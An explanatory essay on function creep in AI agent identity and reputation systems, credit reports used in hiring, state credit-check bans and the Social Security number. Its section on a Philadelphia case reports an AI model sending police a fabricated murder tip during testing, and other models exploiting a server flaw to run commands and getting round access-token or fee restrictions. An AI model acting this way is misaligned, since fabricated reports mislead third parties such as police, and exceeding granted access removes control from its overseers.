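# Function creep in identity and reputation systems built for AI agents

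## What agent identity and reputation systems are, and what counts as function creep

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by itself, using tools such as a browser, an email account or a payment card. Agents now browse, buy and write to strangers on behalf of people and firms, and the strangers often cannot tell who sent them. Engineers, companies and governments are therefore building systems to identify agents, trace what they did and rate how they behaved, so that a person harmed by an agent's mistake can find someone answerable for it. The risk is that others will later use the same records to control what agents, and the people behind them, may do. Scholars call this kind of shift function creep. It has been documented in credit reports, identity databases and platform moderation, but for AI agents it is so far mostly a prediction.

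### A false tip in Philadelphia

In July 2026 an AI model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder, and no one noticed for more than two months. Anthropic had assigned its model Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and perform sample tasks on randomly selected web pages. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that on July 18 the model filled in a form on PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where the police collect information on open homicide cases. The tip began "I may have information regarding this case" and mentioned someone "matching the description" near the street in question, though the page didn't describe a perpetrator. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic: Claude Sent Philadelphia Police False Murder Tip* (2026), Anthropic had forbidden the model to open or sign in to accounts, buy anything, give out personal details or send anything destructive, but had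 not told it to avoid forms.

Anthropic found the tip in its own test logs on September 28 and informed the police on October 7, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). Officers then found it in the site's records, marked as spam; it had never reached an investigator. The department still called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable", as Bot Mutiny noted. Anthropic described the episode in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), alongside others in which Claude models had used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server or had got round restrictions on data that required an access token or a fee. The company judged the real-world impact of all these cases minimal.

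The case supports agent identity less strongly than it first appears to. A label naming the agent and the company running it would have let any officer who read the tip phone Anthropic the same day, but no officer read it. Ten weeks went by because nobody at Anthropic had noticed an entry in the company's own logs. The police could also have used the same label to set the form to reject everything sent by AI agents, including a true tip that a witness had asked an agent to send.

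### Identity, provenance and reputation

Engineers are building systems that do more than name agents, and an example helps to distinguish the parts. Suppose someone asks an agent to buy running shoes for at most 120 dollars. The buyer is the agent's principal, the person or organisation on whose behalf an agent acts. The company that runs the agent's software is the operator. The running copy of the AI system that handles this purchase, with the history of this conversation, is an instance. The operator may have thousands of other instances running at the same time.

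The shop needs to know the agent's identity. The agent can present an identifier, which is a unique string that refers to one agent or instance, and a credential, which is a signed statement about the agent or its principal that the shop can check. It is not obvious what the identifier should refer to. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), a survey of standards and products for agents, separates four kinds of identity.

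| Kind of identity | What it refers to | In the shoe purchase | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | The trained system itself | The model under the shopping assistant, and under many other products | Until retraining |
| Agent | One configuration: standing instructions, persona, tools | The operator's shopping assistant, with a browser and a card | A session or a task |
| Workload | One running process on a machine | The process that sends the order | Briefly |
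| Delegated | Authority from a person or organisation | The buyer's permission to spend up to 120 dollars on shoes | As long as the permission |

A shop that blocked the model after one bad order would turn away every customer whose assistant runs on it. A workload credential is much narrower. It proves that a trusted process is at the other end of the connection but, as Otsuka and colleagues point out, doesn't guarantee what the process will do next. Workload is also the closest to the instance, though it identifies a server process, not a conversation. A separate proposal would give each instance its own ID.

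An agent has no legal personhood, so only the delegated permission links it to someone a court could hold responsible. Otsuka and colleagues hold that each handover must narrow the permission. For example, if the shopping agent passes the payment to another agent, that agent may only pay this shop, up to 120 dollars. The researchers found no deployed standard for checking a chain of several handovers.

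Identity binding means linking an agent's identifier to a legally responsible person or organisation. This can be the operator or the buyer, and the choice affects privacy. If the buyer's agent uses one permanent identifier everywhere, the shoe shop and a pharmacy can compare records and learn that they share a customer. A pairwise pseudonym is a different identifier for each party, so two parties cannot use it to match their records.

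A provenance record is a checkable trail that shows which agent produced an output or took an action, and under whose authority. If two pairs of shoes arrive, somebody has to work out whether the buyer asked for two, the agent made a mistake or a thief used the account. Many organisations could not produce such a record. Otsuka and colleagues cite figures that put the share of organisations giving agents their own identities at only 21.9%, while 45.6% run them on shared API keys, the passwords that programs use to reach one another's services. If ten agents share a key, the log records them all under the same name. In the Philadelphia case a trail did exist, but Anthropic held it internally.

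Reputation concerns how the agent has behaved so far. A reputation score summarizes ratings or incidents, and others use it to decide whether to deal with an agent. A registry is a shared list of agents with their identifiers and, in some designs, their ratings. The shoe shop could look the agent up in a registry and refuse to sell to any agent with a low score. This would be gating, which means making access to a service depend on an identity check or a score.

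Reputation scores don't suit agents well, because an operator can change an agent's instructions, tools or underlying model overnight and keep the identifier. The old ratings then describe an agent that no longer exists. Agents are also easy to copy, so an operator who wants a good score can set up a thousand of them and have them praise one another. This is a Sybil attack, in which someone creates many false identities to manipulate a system that counts identities. Identity binding is one defence, because the people who run the registry can then treat a thousand agents from one company as a single rater. But it also means that a bad score follows the company or the buyer as well as the software.

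Some researchers don't separate identity from reputation. Otsuka and colleagues define AI identity as a continuing relationship between what an agent's makers declare it to be and what others observe it doing. They include behaviour because the same model can respond differently to the same input, so a check at the start of a transaction reveals little about how the transaction will go. But an identity system built on this definition has to collect behaviour as well as names. A shop that wanted only to know whom to bill would be connected to a system that also holds the agent's history of conduct, and could easily start consulting that history.

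### Koops's definition

Whether that small step would count as function creep depends on what the term means. Bert-Jaap Koops, a professor of regulation and technology at Tilburg University, wrote in *The concept of function creep* (2021) that hundreds of publications a year use the phrase to criticise new technology, but that no one had written a paper about the concept itself. He defined function creep as a change in the "proper activity" of a data-processing system that is "imperceptibly transformative and therewith contestable".

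"Proper activity" means what the system is supposed to do, which is narrower than what people can do with it. The online entry *function creep*, which summarises Koops, gives the example of a hammer, whose function is still to hit nails even if somebody uses it to crush a skull. Similarly, a thief who copies the shoe shop's customer records has committed a crime without changing what the records are for. But if the shop starts selling an employment agency monthly access to them, their proper activity has changed, because the new use is part of the business.

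"Imperceptibly transformative" means that the change is one of kind, but people do not see it as one while it happens. In an invented example, the shoe shop logs the identifier of every agent that places an order so that staff can settle refunds. A year later, staff begin to mark identifiers that have many returns. The shop then pools its marks with those of other shops, and some of them stop selling to marked agents. The shops could defend each step as a modest improvement on the last, but data collected to settle refunds now determines which agents some of them will sell to. Koops describes this pattern as change that looks linear but is not.

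An "imperceptible" change can be public. In the abstract for Tilburg University's *TILT seminar*, Koops describes the problem as a change that people have not sufficiently acknowledged as transformative. The shops could announce every step on their websites, and pooling the marks could still be function creep if each announcement presented the step as routine.

Koops's definition also calls the change "therewith contestable", meaning that it is open to challenge because it altered the kind of thing the system is without the discussion that such a change calls for. Calling a change contestable is a much weaker claim than calling it wrong, and the definition doesn't mention damage. The phrase "function creep" still sounds like an accusation because, as Koops notes, it suggests slowness, invisibility, stealth and uncanniness. People who use the term are claiming that a change is large and asking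 for a debate about it.

In that debate, the shops in the example might show that pooled marks cut fraud and kept prices down. A buyer who returns half of what she orders because her shoe size is unusual might reply that no shop will sell to her agent and that she has nowhere to appeal. Settling the matter would take figures on fraud, prices and mistaken refusals, which calling the change function creep doesn't provide. Koops's remedy is a procedure in which the people responsible for a system regularly examine how it works, argue openly that a change fits what the system is supposed to do, and adjust the change where it doesn't. A system could keep its new function after this process and have a better justification for it.

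### Kornweitz's objection

In *Change as a trace of dominant norms*, an essay for the AI Now Institute, Arif Kornweitz argues that the term "function creep" is misleading. Designers build algorithmic systems so that people can repurpose them. A system that controls which workers may enter company grounds can also track attendance or check who is wearing a face mask, and this flexibility is part of what the customer pays for. Function creep, Kornweitz writes, is therefore the "modus operandi" of such systems. Calling it creep presents a routine event as an anomaly and suggests that somebody had the system under control beforehand. Kornweitz adds that people with power usually decide what counts as a system's purpose, so anyone who objects to a deviation from that purpose takes their view of it for granted.

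Mark Andrejevic had already made a similar point in his book *Infoglut*, in a passage that Carrigan (2015) quotes in *the irresistible temptation for algorithmic function creep*. Lenders' tools for estimating credit risk are also used to search for terrorists, and Andrejevic concluded that reusing data was "all but irresistible".

This is plausible as a claim about how often reuse happens, and it is compatible with Koops's definition, which does not require function creep to be rare. But if every reuse counts as function creep, the term covers both a shop that consults its order log to correct a delivery address and one that consults the log to turn customers away. Koops can distinguish these cases by whether the change is one of kind, while Kornweitz's account offers no obvious way to do so.

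The objection is stronger against builders' promises about what a system is for. If they want the system to be adaptable, its stated purpose is weak evidence of how others will use it later. A shared registry of agents is an extreme case, because its builders intend strangers to read it for their own reasons.

Kornweitz's main example comes from humanitarian aid. The United Nations World Food Programme works with local partners in conflict areas to record food recipients' biometric data in a database called SCOPE. The programme then announced a partnership with Palantir, an American data analytics firm with ties to the intelligence sector, to streamline its logistics. Red Crescent workers in Syria warned that the partnership made it look as if they might be supplying data to American agencies, and they feared retribution from the Assad government. The World Food Programme said that Palantir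 had no access to SCOPE data. Kornweitz accepts that Palantir had no access to personal data, but notes that someone might infer facts about groups of recipients from logistics data alone.

The example shows that the prospect of a new use can frighten people before anyone has used the data in a new way. Similarly, a person who expects strangers to read an agent's history may decide not to send the agent to a clinic's website, whatever the registry's rules are. The example does not show that anyone passed aid data to an intelligence agency, and Kornweitz does not report that any worker was harmed. The case is also not function creep as Koops defines it, because SCOPE kept doing what it had done before. Kornweitz acknowledges this and concludes that the definition is too narrow. If the definition covered this case, though, a rumour could be enough to count as function creep. It seems better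 to keep the definition and treat the Syrian case as a related problem, a loss of trust caused by a plausible future use.

Kornweitz also gives a case where repurposing did good. Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues studied an algorithm that gave patients health risk scores, and found that it used the cost of a patient's care as a stand-in for the patient's needs. Hospitals and insurers spend less on Black patients, so the algorithm rated them healthier than white patients who were equally sick. Race was not an input to the algorithm, and the researchers exposed the bias only by including it in their analysis. Kornweitz counts the audit as function creep. Koops probably would not, because a single audit hardly changes a system's proper activity. Still, the study is a useful warning against forbidding all unplanned uses of a scoring system, since such a rule would have kept this bias hidden.

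### Purpose limitation, and what to ask of each system

European law addresses function creep through rules on personal data. Article 5(1)(b) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, requires organisations to collect personal data for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes" and forbids them to process the data further "in a manner that is incompatible with those purposes". Lawyers call this rule purpose limitation, and some want designers to build it into software.

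Function creep and breaches of the rule against using personal data for incompatible purposes can each occur without the other. An employee who looks up a neighbour in a shop's refund records breaks the rule, but the records' function is still to handle refunds. Conversely, if the founders of an agent registry declare at the outset that it exists for "trust and safety", they could later move from listing agents to excluding them and plausibly claim to have stayed within that purpose. Kornweitz observes that it is often unclear which purposes are incompatible, and that police and intelligence agencies with broad mandates can override the rule in the name of national security.

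The rule has another gap when applied to agents, because it protects only personal data. A rating of a company's agent may fall outside it if nobody can connect the rating with a person. Binding the agent's identity to an individual buyer would bring the rating under the rule. This would expose the buyer to the score, but it would also give the buyer a legal claim over how others use it.

To apply either the legal rule or Koops's definition to a system, one has to know its history as well as its technical description, starting with the purpose people first agreed to. One also has to know who is scored, who may read the score and what depends on it. A low rating may attach to a model, an operator or one buyer, and the refusals that follow will affect millions of people, a firm's customers or a single household, respectively. A mark in a public registry affects its subject very differently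 from a mark in one shop's log, and a score could determine a discount or entry to the shop. The history should cover how the readers and the consequences changed, and whether someone decided on the change or it accumulated. If a new use failed to take hold, the history should also cover what prevented it, whether a law, a technical limit, the expense or people's refusal to go along.

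## Credit reports: from lending to hiring, renting and insurance

Lenders in the United States use credit reports to judge whether a borrower will repay. Employers, landlords, insurers and utility companies now use the same reports for other purposes. Starting in 2007, some states barred most employers from using them. Economists have compared those states with the rest of the country, so credit reports are one of the few cases in which researchers have measured what happens when legislators try to ban a new use.

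### The report and the score

Three credit bureaus, Equifax, Experian and TransUnion, compile credit reports. Banks, card issuers and debt collectors send them records of what each customer borrowed and repaid. For each account, a report gives the type of loan, opening date, credit limit, current balance and payment history (Wu and Nelson, 2022, *Mission Creep*). (Kept as a note on the source, both are lawyers at the National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group that opposes most uses of credit reports outside lending.) Lenders can generally choose whether to send records, and some debts, such as payday loans, don't appear. Loan defaults and involuntary account closures stay on file for several years (Congressional Research Service, 2024).

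A credit score is a number that a computer model calculates from the report. Formulas from one company, FICO, produce about 90 percent of the scores that lenders use. The score is meant only to rank borrowers by how likely they are to fall 90 days behind on a debt, usually within the next two years. FICO did not design it to measure honesty, skill at work or careful driving.

Employers receive the credit report but not the score. According to Parthasarathy on the labour law blog OnLabor, they can see the applicant's name and address, credit accounts, payment history, bankruptcies and liens, and any past jobs the applicant mentioned when applying for credit. A lender can refuse everyone below a cut-off score such as 620, the conventional line for "subprime" borrowers, but an employer has to decide what a list of late payments means. Wu and Nelson think the difference matters little to the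 applicant, since a low score reflects the same bad entries that an employer would see.

Any flaw in a credit report reaches everyone who reads it. The Federal Trade Commission found verified errors in the reports of 20 percent of consumers. For 5 percent, or more than 10 million people, the error was serious enough to get them denied a loan or charged more for one. Credit scores also differ widely by race. In 2016 data, more than half of white households had a FICO score above 700, compared with 20.6 percent of Black households.

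### Employers, landlords, insurers and utilities

According to survey figures that Wu and Nelson collected, 19 percent of employers used credit reports in hiring in 1996, 60 percent in 2010 and 47 percent in 2018. The 2018 figure is made up of 16 percent that checked candidates for every position and 31 percent that did so for some. Different organisations ran the surveys, so the overall rise is more certain than the later fall. The credit bureaus encouraged the practice. They each sold a version of their reports for employers, under names such as Equifax Persona and Experian Employment Insight, and suggested that people with better credit were more productive.

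About 90 percent of landlords run credit checks on all prospective tenants, and many automatically reject those with low scores. Experian has told renters that they need a score of at least 620 to get an apartment. Yet Wu and Nelson found no quantitative study showing that a credit report or score predicts who will be a good tenant. They also point out that families tend to pay the rent before their other bills, so a missed card payment may be a poor predictor of whether they will pay next month's rent.

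Car and home insurers have used credit data since the early 1990s, and the evidence for this use is much better. They use a "credit-based insurance score", which is calculated from the same history as the lending score but with different weights. FICO estimates that 95 percent of car insurers and 85 percent of home insurers use one in states that allow it. A study the industry commissioned in 2003 found that people with the lowest scores caused losses 33 percent above average, and those with the highest caused losses 19 percent below. In 2007 the Federal Trade Commission confirmed that the scores predict both the number and the cost of car insurance claims.

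Nobody has established why. One group of researchers suggested that testosterone and dopamine make some people reckless with both money and cars. Wu and Nelson reply that many people's credit suffered during the COVID-19 pandemic because they fell ill or their industry shut down, which has nothing to do with reckless driving. They suspect that the scores partly stand in for race and income, though the Commission found only a slight effect of this kind for race. In Washington State, good drivers with poor credit paid on average 79 percent more for insurance than good drivers with excellent credit.

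Some gas, water and electricity companies use credit scores to decide which customers must pay a deposit. *Discrediting America*, a report by Demos, a policy group that campaigns against these practices, says some hospitals do too. In August 2019 the Department of Homeland Security issued a rule that required officials to consider an immigrant's credit report and score before granting a visa or green card. The Department withdrew the rule in March 2021.

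Most of this fits Koops's definition of function creep. By selling versions for employers, the bureaus made screening workers part of the reports' proper activity. Each step also looked modest, since a shop hiring a cashier wants to know whether the person is reliable with money, just as a bank does with a customer. But the shop's decision affects the person's livelihood, and the scoring models had been tested only on loans.

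### What the Fair Credit Reporting Act allows

The law gives the critics less support. The Fair Credit Reporting Act, which Congress passed in 1970, lets a bureau release a report only to someone with a "permissible purpose". The purposes listed in the Act include lending, but also employment, insurance underwriting, government licences and benefits, and child support. A catch-all provision covers anyone with a "legitimate business need" for the information in a transaction with the consumer.

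The list does exclude some people, such as a curious neighbour or a jealous ex-husband, who have no permissible purpose and cannot lawfully buy a report. The Act also gives consumers the right to see their files and dispute errors, and anyone who turns them down because of a report must tell them so. Employers must give this notice before they finalise the decision. Parthasarathy doubts that the notice achieves much in hiring, because it is almost impossible to check whether an employer complied, and many applicants never learn that they were rejected because of their credit.

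But the same list made the spread legal. It permits credit reports for certain kinds of decision, whether or not a report helps anyone make them. An employer that states an employment purpose and gets the applicant's permission does not have to show the bureau that late payments predict anything about the work. Hiring was already a permitted purpose when few employers checked credit, so the practice could spread to most employers without any change to the list. Purpose limitation could not have stopped this, because the purposes were broad from the start.

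The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces federal employment discrimination law, also challenged credit checks in court, arguing that they unlawfully exclude Black and Hispanic applicants. *Who Benefits from Bans on Employer Credit Checks?* (Friedberg, Hynes and Pattison, 2021) reports that the litigation was largely unsuccessful. In a 2014 case against Kaplan, an education company, the court noted that the Commission ran credit checks for most of its own positions.

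### Does credit history predict job performance?

Shepard (2014), in *Seeking Solutions to Financial History Discrimination*, calls hiring an "off-label" use of credit reports, a term usually applied to prescribing a drug for a condition it was not approved to treat. Employers suppose that applicants in debt are irresponsible, or will be tempted to steal, or will be too worried to concentrate. Research gives little support to these beliefs. The psychologists Laura Koppes Bryan and Jerry Palmer compared employees' credit histories with their appraisals and dismissals and found no relationship, even at a financial services company. Friedberg and colleagues cite other researchers who found that the parts of a report most closely tied to character do not predict wage growth, and that people with a past bankruptcy keep their jobs as long as anyone else. TransUnion's legislative director admitted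 that the company had no research showing a "statistical correlation" between credit reports and job performance or fraud.

This doesn't prove that credit reports are useless to employers. Embezzlement is rare and expensive, and a study of average performance could easily miss a link between it and credit reports, as Friedberg and colleagues point out. Studies of employees also leave out rejected applicants, who may have had the worst reports. Still, the burden of proof should fall on those who sell or use the reports, and neither group has produced the evidence.

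For *The art of deciding with data* (2019), the sociologist Barbara Kiviat asked 57 hiring managers how they use credit reports. She found that they engage in what she calls moral storytelling. A manager sees an unpaid debt, imagines the events that led to it and then tests whether the candidate can give a redeeming explanation. Suppose two applicants each owe 4,000 dollars to a debt collector, and one says the money was for a child's operation while the other says it was for a holiday. The manager may well hire the first and reject the second, even though the numbers in their reports are identical.

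Shepard distrusts this practice, though some people would find it reassuring that a person listens to the applicant and doesn't just apply a cut-off. Employers can rarely check an applicant's story, and she argues that the people who tell it best are likely to be those who understand finance, who are not necessarily the most deserving. She would prefer employers to use a tested statistical formula, which would at least treat identical records the same way. But such a formula needs a real link between credit and conduct at work, and researchers have so far found hardly any.

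### Taking the reports away from employers

Washington became the first state to restrict employer credit checks in 2007. Hawaii followed in 2009, Oregon in 2010, Connecticut, Illinois and Maryland in 2011, California and Vermont in 2012, Colorado and Nevada in 2013, and Delaware in 2014 (Cortés, Glover and Tasci, 2018, *The Unintended Consequences of Employer Credit Check Bans*). Legislators wanted to prevent a cycle in which people lose their jobs, fall behind on their bills and then cannot find work because of the unpaid bills. Economists call these laws bans, but every state exempted some jobs, typically those with access to large sums of money or sensitive data.

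Because the states acted at different times and exempted different jobs, economists could compare people covered by a ban with similar people who were not. To check first whether employers obeyed the bans, Clifford and Shoag (2016), in *No More Credit Score*, used Equifax's counts of employer credit checks in each state from 2009 to 2014. After a ban, checks fell by only 7 to 11 percent relative to other states, so most seem to have continued. The counts are rough and come from a single bureau. They also include checks for exempt jobs, so checks for covered jobs may have fallen further.

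#### People with bad credit found work

Clifford and Shoag then studied employment by census tract, a small neighbourhood, because they had no data linking individuals' credit reports to their jobs. They used a 5 percent sample of American credit files to find the average score in each tract, and government records to find how many residents had jobs. They measured how the employment gap between low-score tracts (those averaging below 620) and other tracts in the same state changed after a ban, then subtracted the change in that gap in states without a ban. This method removes the effects of events that hit a whole state, such as a factory closure, or poor neighbourhoods nationwide, such as a recession.

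Employment in the low-score tracts rose by about 2 to 3 percent, or roughly 35 jobs in a typical tract. In a later version of the paper, Ballance, Clifford and Shoag put the increase at 3.7 to 7.5 percent. The gains were in jobs paying more than $15,000 a year and were largest in government. There was no change in finance, which most of the laws exempt. This pattern is what one would expect if the bans caused the gains. Near state borders, low-score residents also gained more jobs on the side with the ban, which supports the same explanation.

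Friedberg and colleagues studied individuals, using a federal survey that followed 42,030 households from 2008 to 2013 and recorded who had a job in each week. Households also reported whether they had failed to meet their essential expenses in the past year, which the economists treated as a sign of a bad credit report. The proxy is imperfect but reasonable. In a separate survey, 57 percent of people who found it very difficult to pay their bills reported a subprime score, compared with 19 percent of everyone else.

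The study compared 2,888 spells of unemployment among these financially distressed people. A ban raised the chance that someone still out of work would find a job in a given week by about 28 percent. At that rate, they would on average find work seven weeks sooner and earn an extra $3,700. The improvement appeared only among people whose previous job was not exempt from the ban. Under a ban, those who found work were also less likely to lose it soon afterwards, which is some evidence against the theory that credit reports help employers choose better workers.

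An effect of 28 percent is surprisingly large if employers gave up only a tenth of their checks. It could be right if the checks that stopped were the ones that had been keeping people out of jobs, or if Equifax's counts understate the fall in checks. Chance may also explain part of it. When the economists assigned imaginary bans to states at random a thousand times, about 3 percent of the runs gave a stronger result than the real bans. The direction of the effect is better supported than its size, especially since the study of neighbourhoods used entirely different data and found an effect in the same direction.

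#### Employers looked for other signals

The same bans also had an effect their sponsors had not planned. Clifford and Shoag examined 74 million online job advertisements and found that employers in low-score cities asked for more qualifications once they could no longer check credit. The share of advertisements requiring a college degree rose by about 5 percentage points, a 22 percent increase. The average experience required rose by three months, or 26 percent. The economists call this signal substitution, meaning that employers who lose one way of telling applicants apart rely more heavily on others.

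Substitution can hurt the very groups that a ban is supposed to help, and a simple model explains how. Suppose an employer cannot observe how good an applicant is, but knows the average quality of the applicant's group and has a noisy signal, such as a credit report. The employer's best estimate is then a weighted average of the two:

estimate = w × group average + (1 − w) × signal, where w = γ² / (σ² + γ²)

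Here σ is the spread of quality within the group and γ is the noise in the signal. The noisier the signal, the more the employer relies on the group average. In this example, an employer hires anyone with an estimate above 50, and σ and γ are equal, so w is one half. The numbers in the table are invented.

| Applicant | Group average | Credit signal | Estimate with credit check | Estimate without it |
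|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 55 | 40 | 47.5: no job | 55: job |
| Beth | 45 | 60 | 52.5: job | 45: no job |

Beth belongs to the group with the lower average, and her good credit report gets her the job. Once the state bans the report, the employer judges her by her group and hires Anna instead. Judging people by their group is called statistical discrimination. It is illegal in hiring when the group is racial, but difficult to prove.

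Something like this seems to have happened to Black workers. Using census survey data on individuals, Clifford and Shoag found that a ban raised Black unemployment by about 1 percentage point relative to other groups in the same state. The rise was about half as large, and less certain, for people under 22. In *Deleting a Signal*, Bartik and Nelson (2025) estimate that bans cut Black job seekers' job-finding rate by 3 percentage points and raised the rate of involuntary job loss among newly hired Black workers by 4 points.

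Bartik and Nelson also offer a more exact explanation than the one in the table. They argue that each group's average credit matters, but so does how noisy each signal is for each group. They estimate that other screening tools, such as interviews, are around 60 percent noisier for Black applicants than for white ones. If an interviewer finds it harder to judge Black applicants, a strong Black candidate gains less from a good interview and needs written evidence more. A credit report can provide some of that evidence, even though Black applicants have lower scores on average.

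#### Fewer job advertisements

Cortés and colleagues used monthly counts of online vacancies in every US county from 2005 to 2016 to test whether employers advertise fewer jobs when they cannot check applicants' credit. In their 2018 version, vacancies of all kinds fell by 12.4 percent after a ban compared with counties nationwide, and by 9.5 percent compared with neighbouring counties across the state line. People still quote these figures, but the economists have since replaced them. *The Unintended Consequences of Employer Credit Check Bans for Labor Markets* (2019) compares occupations that the bans covered with exempt occupations in the same county, and with the same occupations elsewhere in the country. It puts the fall at 5.5 percent, as does the version published in a journal in 2022.

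The new comparison is better because it cancels out anything else happening in a county's economy. But it measures the gap between covered and exempt jobs, so some of the 5.5 percent could come from employers advertising more exempt jobs. Vacancies fell most in counties with many subprime residents and in occupations that don't need a college education, where employers had no degree to look at instead. In the industries the bans covered, more people also moved directly from one job to another. Cortés and colleagues take this as further evidence of substitution, because already having a job is also a signal to employers, and unemployed applicants lack it.

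The 2018 version also reports that people with subprime scores fell behind on more of their debts after a ban. They may have been less able to pay, or they may have seen less reason to once an employer could no longer find out. If the second explanation is right, credit checks in hiring had been pressuring people to repay their lenders, which is a much wider power than a lender's power to refuse a loan.

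#### Why the studies disagree

Some of these studies find that bans help and others that they do harm, mostly because they counted different people. Friedberg and colleagues note that all of the studies found little or no change in total employment. They estimate that a ban raises the share of financially distressed people in work by about 2 percentage points. Because this group makes up only 18 percent of the labour force, that would add less than half a point to overall employment even if nobody else lost out. Other people probably did lose out. Clifford and Shoag found that gains in tracts with average credit scores below 620 came with losses in tracts averaging between 630 and 650, whose residents had mediocre credit but had previously looked better than other applicants.

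The gains for people in debt and the losses for Black workers can also both be real. Many Black applicants have good credit, and a ban stops employers from seeing it. Friedberg and colleagues could not test this because their survey included too few Black job seekers in the states with bans. The survey also doesn't cover a strong economy. Most of the bans took effect in the years after the 2008 financial crisis, when employers could be choosy, and their effects may be different when workers are scarce.

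Clifford and Shoag found more people at work in neighbourhoods with low credit scores, but Cortés and colleagues found that vacancies fell most steeply in counties with many subprime borrowers. These conflicting results are hard to compare because counties are much larger than neighbourhoods, people commute, and job advertisements don't show who was hired. Employers may have posted fewer openings but given more of them to people with bad credit. No study has followed individual credit reports, applications and hires together, as would be needed to find out.

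Deleting old entries is another way to limit a record, besides banning one use of it. When Sweden deleted three-year-old defaults from the files of pawnshop borrowers, their employment rose substantially. American bureaus delete bankruptcies after seven to ten years, and researchers have found small effects on employment or none. By then the bankruptcy may no longer interest an employer, and most former bankrupts still have other bad entries. Deletion also hides a record from lenders, landlords and others who could still see it under a ban on employer checks.

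### The law in 2026

New York's governor signed the latest state ban on December 19, 2025, and it took effect on April 18, 2026. Mondaq's *No Credit, No Problem* (2026) counts New York as the eleventh state with a ban. The papers by Cortés and colleagues also counted eleven several years earlier, but they included Delaware, whose law covers only public employers. Mondaq's count leaves Delaware out, and adding it brings the total to twelve. There is still no national ban, although the House of Representatives approved one in January 2020.

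The New York statute follows a 2015 New York City law almost word for word, according to Paul Hastings' *New York State Bans Use of Consumer Credit History for Employment Purposes*. It has the usual exceptions, including police work, jobs that require a security clearance, senior financial positions and roles with regular access to trade secrets (Lewandoski 2026, *New York*).

New York's law also addresses a weakness that Shepard identified in the earlier bans. Even if employers cannot ask for credit reports, applicants with excellent credit have a reason to volunteer theirs. Employers may then become suspicious of applicants who stay silent, so those with fairly good credit disclose it too, and so on until only those with the worst credit remain silent. Game theorists call this unravelling, and it can defeat a ban even if no employer asks about credit. According to the Consumer Financial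 Services Law Monitor, New York's definition of credit history covers not only reports and scores but also what the employer learns directly from the individual, such as the number of late payments. An employer who receives an unsolicited credit report therefore may not use it, though they may find it hard to disregard.

However a law defines credit history, employers can switch to screening criteria that fall outside the definition. Employers adopted credit reports without good evidence that they worked, probably because they were convenient. The bureaus had already compiled the files for lenders and could sell another copy cheaply, while testing an applicant's honesty or skill takes time and money. Employers who lose access to the reports still have to sort applications, and they will use whatever other information is available. A warehouse in Buffalo can no longer ask most applicants about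 missed payments, but it can still add a college degree requirement to its job advertisement, as employers in low-score cities did after the earlier bans. Anyone writing rules for agent scores would also face this problem.

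## Identity numbers and databases: Social Security, Eurodac and Aadhaar

Credit reports spread because the bureaus already had the files and could resell them. Identity systems hold much less about each person, sometimes little more than a name and a number, but almost every organisation has a use for them. In the United States, agencies and firms started using the Social Security number, and Congress later made many of the new uses compulsory. The European Union opened its asylum fingerprint database, Eurodac, to the police through published legislation. In India, the Supreme Court stopped private companies from using the national biometric number, Aadhaar, and the government later allowed them to use it again.

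### The Social Security number

The Social Security Board, which ran the new American pension scheme, created the Social Security number in 1936 to keep track of what each worker earned. Names alone were not enough because many people shared them. According to *The Story of the Social Security Number* (2009), a history from the Social Security Administration, creditors and courts confused the Fred Smiths of New York so often that the men founded "Fred Smiths, Incorporated" to sort out the mix-ups. The Board rejected fingerprints because the public associated them with crime. It also promised to show its records only to officials who needed them for Social Security work, and in June 1937 it made this promise its first regulation.

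The promise covered only the Board's own files, so others could still ask for the number. About 40 percent of workers, including farm workers and servants, were outside the scheme and did not need a number. But state unemployment offices began using it to identify workers almost from the start, and some employers preferred applicants who already had one. After a few months the Board gave a number to anyone who applied.

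In 1943 an executive order told federal agencies to use the Social Security number when they set up new systems of permanent accounts. Most were slow to do so until they bought computers in the 1960s. The Civil Service Commission adopted it for federal employees in 1961, the Internal Revenue Service for tax reporting in 1962 and the military for its personnel in 1969. In 1970 Congress required banks to collect every customer's number. A shared number spared each agency the expense of creating its own and made it easy to match one set of records with another.

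Federal law generally doesn't restrict private firms' use of Social Security numbers. Once nearly everyone had one, universities filed student records under it, insurers printed it on membership cards, and credit bureaus used it to match debts to people.

#### What the Privacy Act tried to stop

In 1971 a Social Security Administration task force recommended that the agency do nothing to promote the Social Security number as an identifier. Two years later the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare concluded that a national identifier was undesirable and that the Social Security number was unsuitable as one.

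Congress responded with section 7 of the *Privacy Act of 1974*, which forbids federal, state and local agencies from denying anyone "any right, benefit, or privilege provided by law" for refusing to disclose their Social Security number. Agencies may still insist on the number where a federal statute requires it, or for record systems that were running before 1975 if a law or regulation already required the number to verify identity.

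The exceptions in the Privacy Act defeated much of its rule. One protected many of the uses that had prompted the law, and the other let Congress add new ones one programme at a time. In 1976 Congress authorised states to require the number for taxes, driver's licences and vehicle registration. It added food stamps in 1977, school lunches in 1981, student loans in 1986 and blood donation in 1988. A mother who applied for her son's school lunches in 1982 had to give the numbers of all the adults in the household, and the Privacy Act did not protect her because a federal statute required the disclosure. The Congressional Research Service (2014) concluded that the exceptions and later statutes left "only minimal restrictions" on government use.

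Even where section 7 applies, an agency may ask for a Social Security number. The Department of Justice explains that the agency breaks the rule only if it also denies the person something for refusing. Most people who see a box for the number on an official form will presumably fill it in. Section 7 does not cover private firms.

None of these laws created a national identifier, which the 1973 report had advised against, but together they came close. This fits Koops's definition of function creep well, since each statute concerned one programme and looked like a minor administrative detail. The government reversed a few steps. Congress repealed a requirement to show the number on driver's licences in 1999, and a 2008 executive order made the number optional in new federal systems. By then the agency had issued more than 450 million numbers.

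#### From identifier to password

The most harmful new use of the Social Security number was to authenticate customers, which no statute had ordered. The Federal Trade Commission's *Security in Numbers* (2008) distinguishes identification, which is finding the right customer's record, from authentication, which is checking that the customer is who she claims to be. Businesses used the number for both, even though an identifier works only if many organisations share it and an authenticator works only if it stays secret. A caller who could recite a customer's number got access to her account, although her employer, university and insurer all had the same number on file.

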